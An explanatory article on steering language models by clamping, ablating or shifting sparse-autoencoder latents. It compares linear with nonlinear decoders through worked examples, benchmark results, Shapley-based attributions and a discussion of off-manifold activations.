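# Steering and causal interventions on the latents of nonlinear dictionaries

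## Editing a latent when the decoder is linear

At every stage of its computation, a language model represents text as long lists of unlabelled numbers. A dictionary method rewrites one such list as a short list of active components, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as a bridge, a programming error or the Portuguese language. Researchers read these components to find out what a model represents. They also edit them, raising or lowering one component while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. Editing is the stronger test because a component can respond to every mention of a bridge without affecting what the model then writes about bridges.

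Most of this work relies on dictionaries with a linear decoder, which reconstructs the model's activations from the latents by a weighted sum. Newer designs replace the sum with a nonlinear function, which makes editing a latent less simple than in the linear case.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An *activation* is the vector that the model holds at one layer and one token position. Most of the interventions below act on the *residual stream*, a running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to. A change to the stream at one layer therefore reaches every later layer. *Steering* means changing a model's output by editing its activations while it runs.

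### The sparse autoencoder

The standard dictionary method is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, motivates it with two hypotheses. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The second, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. If both are right, it makes sense to look for a large set of directions, with each activation using only a few of them.

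An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* maps an activation x to a *code* z, a list of values much longer than x, with one value for each *latent* (most papers say "feature"):

z = ReLU(Wx + a)

Here W and a are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The *decoder*, D, maps the code back to an activation:

D(z) = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dᵢ, the *decoder direction* of latent i, is a fixed vector with the same dimension as x, and b is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared distance between x and D(z) plus a penalty that pushes most latent values to zero. Variants of the SAE differ mainly in the encoder. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses an encoder that zeroes any value below a learned threshold. The encoder is nonlinear even in the standard design, so "linear dictionary" refers to a dictionary whose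 decoder is linear.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at a given token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The rest, x − D(z), is the *reconstruction error*. It accounts for up to 35% of the variance, so it matters for how an experimenter carries out an edit.

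### Clamping, ablating and shifting

An edit changes one latent value and leaves the others alone. Write z′ for the edited code. There are three common edits:

- Clamp latent i to a chosen value c: z′ᵢ = c
- Ablate it: z′ᵢ = 0
- Shift it by a fixed amount s: z′ᵢ = zᵢ + s

Ablating a latent means clamping it to zero. Studies choose c differently. Templeton and colleagues set it to a multiple of the largest value the latent reaches on ordinary text. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) base it on the largest value in the code being edited, because they argue that the same constant can have very different effects on different tokens and prompts.

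The edited code then has to go back into the model, and there are two ways to do that. One is to discard the activation and put the decoded code in its place:

x′ = D(z′)

Bhalla and colleagues do this. The other is to keep the activation and add only the difference that the edit makes:

x′ = x + D(z′) − D(z)

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use this second rule in *Steering LLMs?*, taking it from Templeton and colleagues. Their version has a slightly different order but gives an identical result. They compute the reconstruction error first and add it back to D(z′) at the end.

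When an edit changes nothing, so that z′ = z, adding the difference leaves the activation as it was, but replacing the activation with D(z) discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Under replacement, comparing the edited run with the ordinary run therefore measures the effects of both the edit and the SAE's reconstruction error. A run on the unedited reconstruction would separate the two effects.

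With a linear decoder the difference has a very simple form. Subtract one sum from the other. The offset b cancels, and so does every term whose latent kept its value:

D(z′) − D(z) = (z′ᵢ − zᵢ)dᵢ

When the decoder is linear, editing a latent changes the activation by the change in the latent times its decoder direction. The activation therefore moves along the same direction in every context, regardless of the other latents' values, and the distance it moves is proportional to the change in the latent. Editing two latents together also has the same effect as editing each alone and summing the resulting changes.

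In a toy example, the activation has two entries and the latent's decoder direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The table lists what each edit adds to the activation, depending on the latent's value before the edit.

| Edit | Latent stood at 0 | Latent stood at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 5 | (3, 4) | (1.8, 2.4) |
| Ablate | (0, 0) | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| Shift by 3 | (1.8, 2.4) | (1.8, 2.4) |

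The size of the change depends on the input, because clamping moves the latent from its original value to a fixed one. The direction is the same for every input, apart from the sign, so every entry in the table is a multiple of (0.6, 0.8). If the experimenter also shifts a second latent, with direction (1, 0), by 2, this adds (2, 0) in either column, and the two edits together add (5, 4) or (3.8, 2.4) in the clamping row.

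Shifting a latent adds the same vector everywhere, so it doesn't need the encoder, and much of the literature defines steering this way. *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the activation. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does the same, scaling the multiple by a value such as the latent's maximum. In practice, shifting differs little from clamping. Clamping a latent to c is the same as shifting it by c when the latent is at zero, and in a sparse code nearly all latents are at zero on nearly every token.

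Linearity also makes extreme edits easy to compute. Templeton and colleagues took a latent that responds to errors in code and clamped it to minus five times its maximum, on a prompt where a Python function contained a misspelt variable name. The model then predicted the output that correct code would have given. A ReLU encoder never produces a negative value, so no input could have given the latent this value, but the linear decoder still turns it into a subtraction along a known direction. This does not show that the model would ever form the resulting activation by itself. With a nonlinear decoder, a negative value may not act as a subtraction along a known direction, and the direction of an edit can change with the other active latents.

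A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread distinguishes the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave in a mathematically linear way, and treats linearity as much more fundamental. If some features turned out to need several dimensions, most existing methods would need little change. But if features turned out not to be linear, researchers would have to reconsider basic questions, such as how to think about a network's weights.

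### From the activation to the output

None of the three properties carries over to the text that the model writes, because the layers after the edit are nonlinear. For example, current transformers typically rescale an activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. If an experimenter adds t times the direction d to x, then for small t the next layer receives x tilted slightly towards d. For very large t it receives almost pure d, with little of the context information in x, and doubling t again hardly changes the layer's input. The effect of an edit can also depend on context. A linear decoder adds the same vector whatever the activation, but that vector can move the output by different amounts when added to different activations.

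Measurements suggest that the output does not change in proportion to the edit. Anthropic studied 29 latents related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet and found a "sweet spot" of steering strength that all 29 shared, using accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, as a proxy for the model's general capability. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found that at earlier layers the presence of the target concept in the output rises with steering strength and then falls.

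### How well linear steering works

The best-known demonstrations come from Templeton and colleagues. With the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge set to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. With a latent for addition set to five times its maximum, the model described a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as returning a sum, and gave the answer 3. These results are striking, but they come from a few latents that the researchers picked, so they don't show how often a latent steers well.

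AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, measures how well steering methods work. A model receives ordinary instructions while the experimenter steers it towards a concept, and a second language model rates each response 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. SAE latents, steered by adding the decoder direction, scored 0.165 out of 2. Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894, and LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, scored 0.615.

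Two other methods tested in AxBench also steer by adding a multiple of a fixed vector, which is the same kind of edit that a linear decoder makes. DiffMean, which uses the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, scored 0.239. ReFT-r1, which learns a single steering direction from labelled examples, scored 0.543, more than three times the score of SAE latents. The low SAE score alone is therefore not evidence that linear edits are the problem. The cause could just as easily be the choice of vector.

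Bhalla and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about SAEs using the replacement method. They tested four models, including GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, on 210 open-ended prompts. SAEs did worse than methods that read an activation directly in terms of the model's vocabulary, and interventions often made the text less coherent and fell short of prompting. They suspected that poor labels explained the SAE result. SAE latents are learned without predefined meanings, so a person or another model has to label them afterwards, and the labels are often wrong.

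Jørgensen and Hansen followed up that suspicion in a reply to AxBench. They used SAEs with 131,000 latents, only about ten of them active per token, at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B-it. They collected posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and matched latents to tags by how well a latent's activity on a post predicted the tag. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little causal effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. They clamped each of these latents at strengths from 100 to 575, adding back the reconstruction error, and chose the best strength by cross-validation over 20 instructions. On several forums the scores were level with AxBench's figure for LoRA, but they stayed below prompting.

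Clamping is unlikely to have produced the improvement, since it is nearly the same as adding the direction. Jørgensen and Hansen also scored 100 random latents under their existing public labels and got results largely in line with AxBench's low ones, which suggests that the improvement came from how the latents were chosen and labelled. Choosing a strength for each latent may also have helped. Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wang and colleagues say it chose a strength for each concept, so it is unclear how much the two setups differed.

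The parity with LoRA is tentative because the LoRA figure comes from AxBench's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher on those tags than in the original benchmark, possibly because the model understands one-word tags more easily, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Their pipeline also starts from latents that have a good label and some effect, which favors SAEs more than starting from a desired concept that may have no matching latent. However, they left layer 17 and four of the forums out of all tuning, so the result isn't just a product of fitting. Their steering worked poorly on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. They call this kind of steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a latent means than for running a product.

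One plausible way to choose latents for steering is to pick the ones that are easiest to interpret. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea on whole SAEs, checking whether more interpretable SAEs are also better at steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity, each with about 16,000 latents. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe a latent from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench score. The two rankings agreed weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.298 (1 means identical rankings, 0 unrelated and −1 reversed). Given two of the SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better at steering about 65% of the time. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among the densest.

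Tan and colleagues found a comparable gap for single latents. They asked ten AI agents to search Gemma Scope dictionaries for the latent that best matched each of 20 concepts, and compared the agents' picks with latents chosen by human experts. The best agent's latents scored 92.91 out of 100 at distinguishing texts about the concept from near misses, against 98.92 for the experts'. The best agent scored 31.47 on steering, against 57.75 for the experts, so a latent that detects a concept almost perfectly may still be poor at steering the model toward it. The steering score counts only the gain over both the unsteered model and a random direction of the same length, which makes the experts' score decent evidence that specific decoder directions have causal effects beyond those of an arbitrary change to the activation.

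Wang and colleagues therefore tried choosing latents by how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Without selection, their SAEs scored 0.133, 0.171 and 0.142 on the three models. An existing selector, which also uses a latent's effect on the output, raised these scores to 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255, and the new one raised them to 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over the existing selector, but the improvement calculated from these averages is closer to 30%. They also report that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes after selection, with a coefficient of −0.069. However, that coefficient relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, and an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain. It remains open whether, among latents that steer well, the more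 interpretable ones steer worse.

The raw scores are firmer evidence that the choice of latents matters. With the same models and the same linear editing rule, picking better latents roughly doubled the steering score. To show that a nonlinear decoder steers better, researchers therefore need to show that it outscores a linear decoder whose latents were chosen with equal care.

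## Why the same edit has different effects under a nonlinear decoder

When an edit changes one latent under a linear decoder, the terms for the other latents cancel in D(z′) − D(z), leaving a multiple of the edited latent's decoder direction. A nonlinear decoder may have no separate terms to cancel, so the experimenter has to compute the difference from the whole code, including the latents that the edit doesn't change.

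*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) steers a model towards a chosen language by adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the latent code, decoding the result and adding back the reconstruction error. With a linear decoder, this adds the same vector to every activation, but the same steps can add a different vector at each token if the decoder is nonlinear.

### A worked example

A decoder with two latents and three outputs is enough to break all three linear properties:

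D(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1))

The first two entries copy the latents. The third is a ReLU unit that stays at zero until the latents sum to more than 1.

| Code (z₁, z₂) | Decoder output |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (2, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |

Raising z₁ from 0 to 1 adds (1, 0, 0) to the decoder's output when z₂ is 0, but (1, 0, 1) when z₂ is 1, so the direction of the change depends on z₂. The change also isn't proportional to the edit. When z₂ is 0, raising z₁ from 0 to 2 adds (2, 0, 1) rather than twice the first change, (2, 0, 0).

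The effects of separate edits are also no longer additive. Starting from (1, 1), ablating the first latent changes the output by (−1, 0, −1), and ablating the second changes it by (0, −1, −1). These changes sum to (−1, −1, −2), but ablating both latents changes the output by only (−1, −1, −1). Summing the separate effects counts the change in the third entry twice.

Encoder errors also matter more than they do with a linear decoder, where a wrong value for z₂ would not change the effect of an edit to z₁. Suppose the activation is (0, 1, 0), so the right code is (0, 1), but the encoder misses the second latent and returns (0, 0). Clamping z₁ to 1 then adds (1, 0, 0) instead of (1, 0, 1). Adding back the reconstruction error restores the missing 1 in the second entry but not in the third, because the experimenter computes that error before the edit.

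### Local directions and interactions

The *local direction* of latent i at a code z is the derivative ∂D/∂zᵢ, the rate at which the decoder's output changes with zᵢ. These vectors are the columns of the *Jacobian*, the matrix of the decoder's first derivatives. A linear decoder has the same Jacobian at every code, and its column i is the decoder direction dᵢ. In the worked example, the local direction of the first latent is (1, 0, 0) where z₁ + z₂ is below 1 and (1, 0, 1) where it is above 1. Where z₁ + z₂ = 1, the ReLU has a corner and the derivative does not exist.

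A larger edit adds up the local directions along its path. Raising z₁ from 0 to 2 with z₂ at 0 adds (1, 0, 0) over the first half of the path and (1, 0, 1) over the second half, for a total of (2, 0, 1).

The *mixed second derivative*, ∂²D/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ, measures how fast the local direction of latent i changes as latent j changes. If it is zero everywhere, latent j does not affect what an edit to latent i does. *The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles et al., 2020) uses this to train image generators whose latents interact less. The penalty is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Before the penalty was applied, a generator trained on sketches and photographs of shoes had no latent that reliably turned one into the other. The sixth latent switched the image from sketch to photograph at different values in two of the three samples shown, and never in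 the third. After further training with the penalty, the switch happened at zero in all three.

A latent with a consistent effect can still lack a single clear meaning. One of their generators was trained on scenes with two objects whose colors varied independently. After the penalty, one latent controlled both colors.

Second derivatives can miss interactions between latents in ReLU networks. These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, as *SmoothHess* (2023) points out. In the worked example, the mixed second derivative is zero at every code where it exists, and an experimenter who sampled it would wrongly conclude that the two latents never interact. *SmoothHess* smooths the network with Gaussian noise before differentiating, while *Explaining Explanations* (2020) replaces each ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of the same function. In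 the example, a softplus of sharpness 10 gives the third entry a mixed second derivative of 2.5 on the line z₁ + z₂ = 1, but only about 0.0005 at (0, 0). Sharpness 20 would double the value on the line, so the measured interaction depends on the smoothing as well as the decoder.

Peebles and colleagues avoid exact derivatives by taking finite steps, typically of 0.1. From (0, 0), a step of 0.1 in both latents stops far short of the line and still shows no interaction. For edits as large as those used in steering, it is better to measure across the edit itself. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, define a discrete version of the mixed second derivative for features that are either present or absent. Applied to the example, it is:

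D(1, 1) − D(1, 0) − D(0, 1) + D(0, 0) = (0, 0, 1)

The result would be zero if the two latents did not interact over this range. It equals the difference between the effect of ablating both latents together and the sum of the effects of ablating each separately.

### From linear decoders to general networks

Nonlinear decoders differ in how much of the linear picture they lose. The mildest departure is an *additive* decoder, in which each latent has its own curve:

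D(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + fₘ(zₘ)

If the decoder sums a separate function fᵢ(zᵢ) of each latent, changing zᵢ to z′ᵢ adds fᵢ(z′ᵢ) − fᵢ(zᵢ) to the output, whatever the values of the other latents. For example, if f₁(z₁) = (z₁, z₁²), raising z₁ from 0 to 1 adds (1, 1), and raising it from 1 to 2 adds (1, 3). The effects of edits to different latents still add up. The only difference from a linear decoder is that an edit's effect is not proportional to the change in the latent and has no single fixed direction, because the latent moves the activation along a curve. A more flexible version groups the latents into *blocks* and applies a separate function to each block, so latents can interact within a block but not across blocks.

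*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a decoder with continuous second derivatives is additive exactly when every mixed second derivative between latents in different blocks is zero everywhere. The result requires the smoothness condition, because the ReLU example has zero mixed derivatives wherever they exist and still isn't additive.

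Polynomial decoders allow products of latents. With pairwise products, each unit of latent j adds a fixed vector to the local direction of latent i, so all three linear properties fail, but in a regular way. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) rank such decoders by how much blocks of latents interact. At the first level, different blocks affect different outputs. At the second, blocks can affect the same output but cannot change each other's effects, so the decoder is additive. At the third, a latent in one block can change the effect of a latent in another, but no third latent can alter how it does so. Decoders at this level add a separate function of each block to pairwise products of latents from different blocks, and this level includes every additive decoder.

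A general neural network has no such limit. Any latent may change the effect of any other, and a third latent may change how those two interact.

| Decoder | What an edit to one latent depends on | Is the change proportional to the edit? | Do separate edits add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The change in that latent | Yes | Yes |
| Additive | The latent's start and end values, plus any others in its block | No | Yes, between blocks |
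| Polynomial | Also the other latents, through products of limited order | No | No, but the gap is a polynomial |
| General network | Potentially the whole code | No | No |

The choice of decoder also affects how much we can learn about the latents from the data. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* that recovering the latents behind an unrestricted nonlinear decoder is ill-posed, because too many different codes explain the same data. They prove that some structure can still be recovered. For instance, given two groups of outputs, the latents that influence both can be separated from those that influence only one. Recovering every latent requires further conditions, such as a sufficiently varied pattern of which latents influence which outputs.

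### What an additive decoder guarantees

Additive decoders allow a much stronger result. Lachapelle and colleagues assume that the data come from a true set of latents passed through an additive decoder, and that a learned encoder and additive decoder reconstruct the data perfectly. They prove that each learned block then corresponds to exactly one true block, though the blocks may be in a different order and each may use a different scale or coordinates.

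The proof works only if the true decoder is sufficiently nonlinear. To see why, suppose two of the outputs are z₁ and z₁², and a learned code splits z₁ across two latents u and w, so that z₁ = u + w. The second output is then u² + 2uw + w². An additive decoder, which adds a function of u to a function of w, can't produce the cross term 2uw, so it can't reconstruct the data. Using z₁ = √(u + w) instead makes the second output additive but the first non-additive. No smooth formula for z₁ that depends on both u and w makes both outputs additive.

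This argument fails if the true decoder is linear. Splitting z₁ into u + w then creates no cross terms, and any invertible mixture of the latents reconstructs the data equally well. A linear decoder alone therefore can't determine which directions are right, so an SAE has to rely on its sparsity penalty to choose among them.

Lachapelle and colleagues' second result is that if the training data includes a value a of the first block and a value b of the second, but never both together, the learned decoder still gives the right output for the pair. It has learned f₁(a) and f₂(b) separately, up to constants that cancel, and only has to add them. This matters for steering, which often switches a latent on in a context where it would normally be inactive. In the ReLU example, if the training data contained only codes with z₁ + z₂ at most 1, the third entry would always be zero, and a decoder that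 always put zero there would fit perfectly. Editing the code to (1, 1) would then produce (1, 1, 0) instead of (1, 1, 1). The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the true decoder is additive, which the training data alone can't establish.

Their experiments used small synthetic images of two colored balls. In one set, the balls moved only up and down, and the training images never showed both in the upper half. The researchers trained each model from ten random starting points and scored how closely its latents matched the true positions, with 100 being perfect. Additive decoders scored 91.5 on average and non-additive ones 70.6. On images with both balls in the upper half, the scores were 89.5 and 73.7. When the balls could also move sideways, additive decoders scored 92.2 and non-additive ones 53.9 if the positions were independent, and 99.9 and 78.1 if they were dependent. Both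 types reconstructed the training images well, so it was not possible to tell from a low reconstruction error which models had found the right latents.

These experiments compare two kinds of nonlinear decoder, with no linear control. The researchers also designed the data to satisfy most of the theory's assumptions. In the sideways condition, for example, they removed every image in which one ball hid part of the other, because an additive decoder can't represent occlusion.

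The theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary SAE. When each latent forms its own block, the nonlinearity condition requires at least twice as many outputs as latents, but an SAE has far more latents than outputs. For example, *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) trains dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries, while the condition would require at least 32,768. The theorem also assumes that the true latents vary freely in every direction around typical codes, whereas a sparse code holds nearly all latents at exactly zero. The theorem is a reason to expect that additive decoders can be well-behaved, but it does not guarantee that an SAE with curved latents would find the model's real features.

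Brady and colleagues extend both guarantees to decoders with pairwise products between blocks, and conjecture that the guarantees also hold for higher-order products. Products let a decoder represent how one concept alters another's appearance, such as when an object is reflected in its neighbor. To test the idea on images, they trained a transformer decoder with two extra loss terms, one penalising attention to several blocks at once and one limiting the information in the latents. On scenes with reflective objects, a score for how far each pixel depended on a single block rose from 54.8 to 83.8. The information limit alone gave 80.3 and the interaction penalty alone gave 51.6, so the experiment is weak evidence that penalising interactions is enough to separate concepts.

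### Four answers to "what does this latent do?"

Under a linear decoder, the question has one answer, dᵢ, but a nonlinear decoder allows at least four reasonable answers, which can differ.

The local direction takes the least computation and describes very small edits exactly. At (0, 0) in the worked example, the local direction for the first latent is (1, 0, 0). This misses the effect on the third entry, which appears as soon as z₁ passes 1 or the second latent becomes active.

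The finite change D(z′) − D(z) is the right quantity for a specific intervention because it is exactly what the experimenter adds to the activation. But it describes only one edit in one context. If someone tested the first latent only on inputs where z₂ was 0, every test would give (1, 0, 0), and none would reveal the interaction.

Averaging the finite change over many contexts gives a more general description. If z₂ is 0 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, raising z₁ from 0 to 1 adds (1, 0, 0.5) on average, although the decoder never adds that vector in either context. Averages can be more misleading when effects have opposite signs. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) gives an example in which a feature's average effect is almost flat although the feature clearly influences the prediction. It recommends plotting a separate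 curve for each input.

We can also quantify the spread with variance. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses the variance of a feature's effect across contexts to measure how strongly it interacts with other features. In the example, the third entry of the change is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.5. Reporting the spread next to the average would show readers that no single vector describes the latent well.

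An average also depends on which contexts it includes. Suppose the two latents are never active together and z₁ never exceeds 1. Setting z₁ to 1 on every input, including those where z₂ is 1, creates the code (1, 1), which never occurs naturally. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) describes an alternative called accumulated local effects. It averages the local direction at each value of a latent only over inputs where the latent already has that value, then adds up these averages as the value rises. Here it gives (1, 0, 0), because z₂ is 0 whenever z₁ is active. This describes well how the output changes as the latent varies naturally. For steering, the average should include the unnatural combinations, because clamping a latent produces them.

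The fourth answer comes from the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. In machine learning the members are usually a model's inputs, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that they can be internal parts of the model, so they can be latents too. The calculation switches on the active latents one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each latent adds when it is switched on. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) explains that this can be done separately for each entry of the output, so the result for each latent is a vector.

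For the code (1, 1), turning on z₁ adds (1, 0, 0) if z₂ is still off and (1, 0, 1) if z₂ is already on, so the Shapley value of z₁ is the mean of the two, (1, 0, 0.5). The Shapley value of z₂ is (0, 1, 0.5). The two values sum to (1, 1, 1), the full difference between D(1, 1) and D(0, 0), so no part of the output is counted twice or left out. Summing the effects of single ablations does not guarantee this. The Shapley value of z₁ matches the earlier average of (1, 0, 0.5) by coincidence. If z₂ were 1 on only a quarter of inputs, the average would be (1, 0, 0.25), but the Shapley value for this code would stay the same.

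The Shapley value doesn't show the interaction between the two latents separately. The third entry is nonzero only because both latents are active, and the method splits it equally between them. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the general rule that each of the t members of a joint effect receives 1/t of it. From the two vectors alone, a reader couldn't tell a joint effect from two independent effects of 0.5. Dhamdhere and colleagues' index fixes this by giving pairs their own share. In the example, it assigns (1, 0, 0) to the first latent, (0, 1, 0) to the second and (0, 0, 1) to the pair.

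Another difficulty is the amount of computation. With 64 active latents, an exact Shapley calculation covers 2⁶⁴ subsets, about 18 billion billion, so researchers would have to sample the orders in which latents are added. Most of those subsets are also partial codes that the encoder may never produce for any real input.

### Why one steering vector is only an approximation

An experimenter could use any of these four vectors as a steering vector, multiplying it by a strength and adding it to every activation without running the dictionary. This replaces the nonlinear edit with a linear one and introduces two kinds of error.

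The first comes from the size of the edit. For a smooth decoder, shifting latent i by s changes the output by

s · ∂D/∂zᵢ + ½s² · ∂²D/∂zᵢ²

plus terms of higher order in s. A steering vector taken from the local direction keeps only the first term, so its error grows roughly with the square of the strength. This is a serious limitation when experimenters clamp latents to several times their usual maximum, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

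The second error comes from applying the vector in a different context. If latent j differs by Δⱼ from its value at the code where the experimenter read off the vector, the local direction of latent i shifts by about Δⱼ · ∂²D/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ. An additive decoder with one latent per block has only the first error. The ReLU example has both: the vector (1, 0, 0), read at (0, 0), omits a change of (0, 0, 1) in the output when applied at strength 2 in the same context, and omits the same change at strength 1 when z₂ is 1.

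For an edit of fixed size, averaging its effect over contexts gives the single vector with the smallest mean squared error. That error equals the variance of the effect across contexts. If z₂ is 0 in half of the contexts and 1 in the other half, the average is (1, 0, 0.5), and its third entry is off by 0.5 in every context.

An approximation that reproduces the decoder's edit less accurately may still steer just as well or better, because the decoder's own edit may be a poor one and the model's later layers respond nonlinearly to their input. However, the approximation changes what a steering experiment tests. Koromilas and colleagues train a decoder that includes products of latents, but they steer by adding a multiple of dᵢ + dⱼ, the linear directions of two latents, without the product terms. This tests whether training with a nonlinear decoder yields better fixed directions. To test the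 context-dependent edit itself, they would have to encode each activation, change the two latents and add D(z′) − D(z) at every token.

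## When an edited activation is one the model would never produce

An experimenter can compute D(z′) − D(z) for any edited code z′ and add it to the activation, but the result may not resemble anything the model forms on real text. The later layers still turn such an activation into an output, but training adjusted them only on activations that real text produced. Suppose clamping a latent makes a model write about bridges. The edit may work through the computation the model uses on text about bridges, or through one that no real input triggers. In the second case, the experiment reveals little about what the latent normally does.

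The *activation manifold* is the region where the model's activations on real inputs lie. It is often curved and has far fewer dimensions than the activation space. An edited activation outside it is *off-manifold*. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely equals no activation that any prompt produces, at least in transformers with smooth activation functions. Prompts are countable, so their activations are a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a shift from one point has zero probability of landing on another. Requiring an exact match would therefore make even tiny edits off-manifold, so the definition uses a region, and the experimenter has to decide how far it extends around the natural activations.

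### Ordinary edits already leave the manifold

Combining parts of two natural activations can produce one that lies off the manifold. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts with a class whose activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41r from the center.

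They prove that every such swap stays within a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. A convex set with this property must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the set is a ball or a tilted ellipse, swapping some coordinates between two of its activations will produce an activation outside it for at least one choice of pair and coordinates.

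The theorem doesn't depend on what the coordinates represent, so it also applies to codes. Clamping a latent to the value it has on another input replaces one coordinate of a code with the same coordinate from another. If two latents never fire together on real text, clamping one to a nonzero value while the other is active produces a code that no real input has, whether the decoder is linear or not.

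Grant and colleagues then measured three common interventions on Llama-based models. One adds the difference between the mean activations of two conditions, and another replaces activations with their SAE reconstructions. The third is an *interchange intervention*, which replaces part of the model's internal state on one input with the same part computed on another. They used a version of *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to choose the part. DAS learns directions to swap so that the output changes as a hypothesis about the model predicts. They compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the average distance that the points in one set must travel to turn it into the other. This distance was larger than the natural baseline for all three interventions. The SAE test used a linear decoder and clamped no latents, so it shows the effect of reconstruction error rather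 than steering.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, found a similar gap using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations. In a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, the distance from real activations was 1.99 for SAE reconstructions and 0.22 for a second sample of real activations.

They also tested whether the gap matters for steering. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic samples, on a billion activations. After each steering edit, they added noise to the activation and used the diffusion model to remove it, which moved the activation closer to natural ones. Across 500 SAE directions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this improved the trade-off between expressing the concept and writing fluently. Some of the damage from linear steering therefore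 seems to come from moving activations off the manifold.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

Grant and colleagues call an edited activation *divergent* if it lies outside the natural range, and argue that divergence can be harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change what the layer computes. More generally, a change is harmless to many claims about behavior if it leaves the output the same for every activation under study.

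Divergence is harmful, or "pernicious", when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. Their example is a network with three ReLU units that read a four-entry activation. The network outputs class A if the sum of the units is positive. Class A's natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0), which turns on the first unit, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which turns on the second. Class B's are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which turn on none. The third unit stays at zero on all four.

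The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which flips the answer to class A as intended. But only the third unit is active, so the flip comes from a computation that never occurs on natural inputs. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would count this as a success.

When Grant and colleagues project the edited activation onto the segment between the two class-A activations, the third unit switches off and the answer no longer flips. They conclude that divergence caused the flip. But the projected point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of the two class-A activations, and the network doesn't assign this point to class A either. Projecting onto straight lines between natural activations can therefore also produce points off the manifold.

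A harmful edit may also pass every test in one set of contexts and fail in another. In an extended version of the network, the edited activation gives class A while an added context value is below 0.75, and a third class once it reaches 0.75. Without the edit, the output changes to the third class only when the context value reaches 1.

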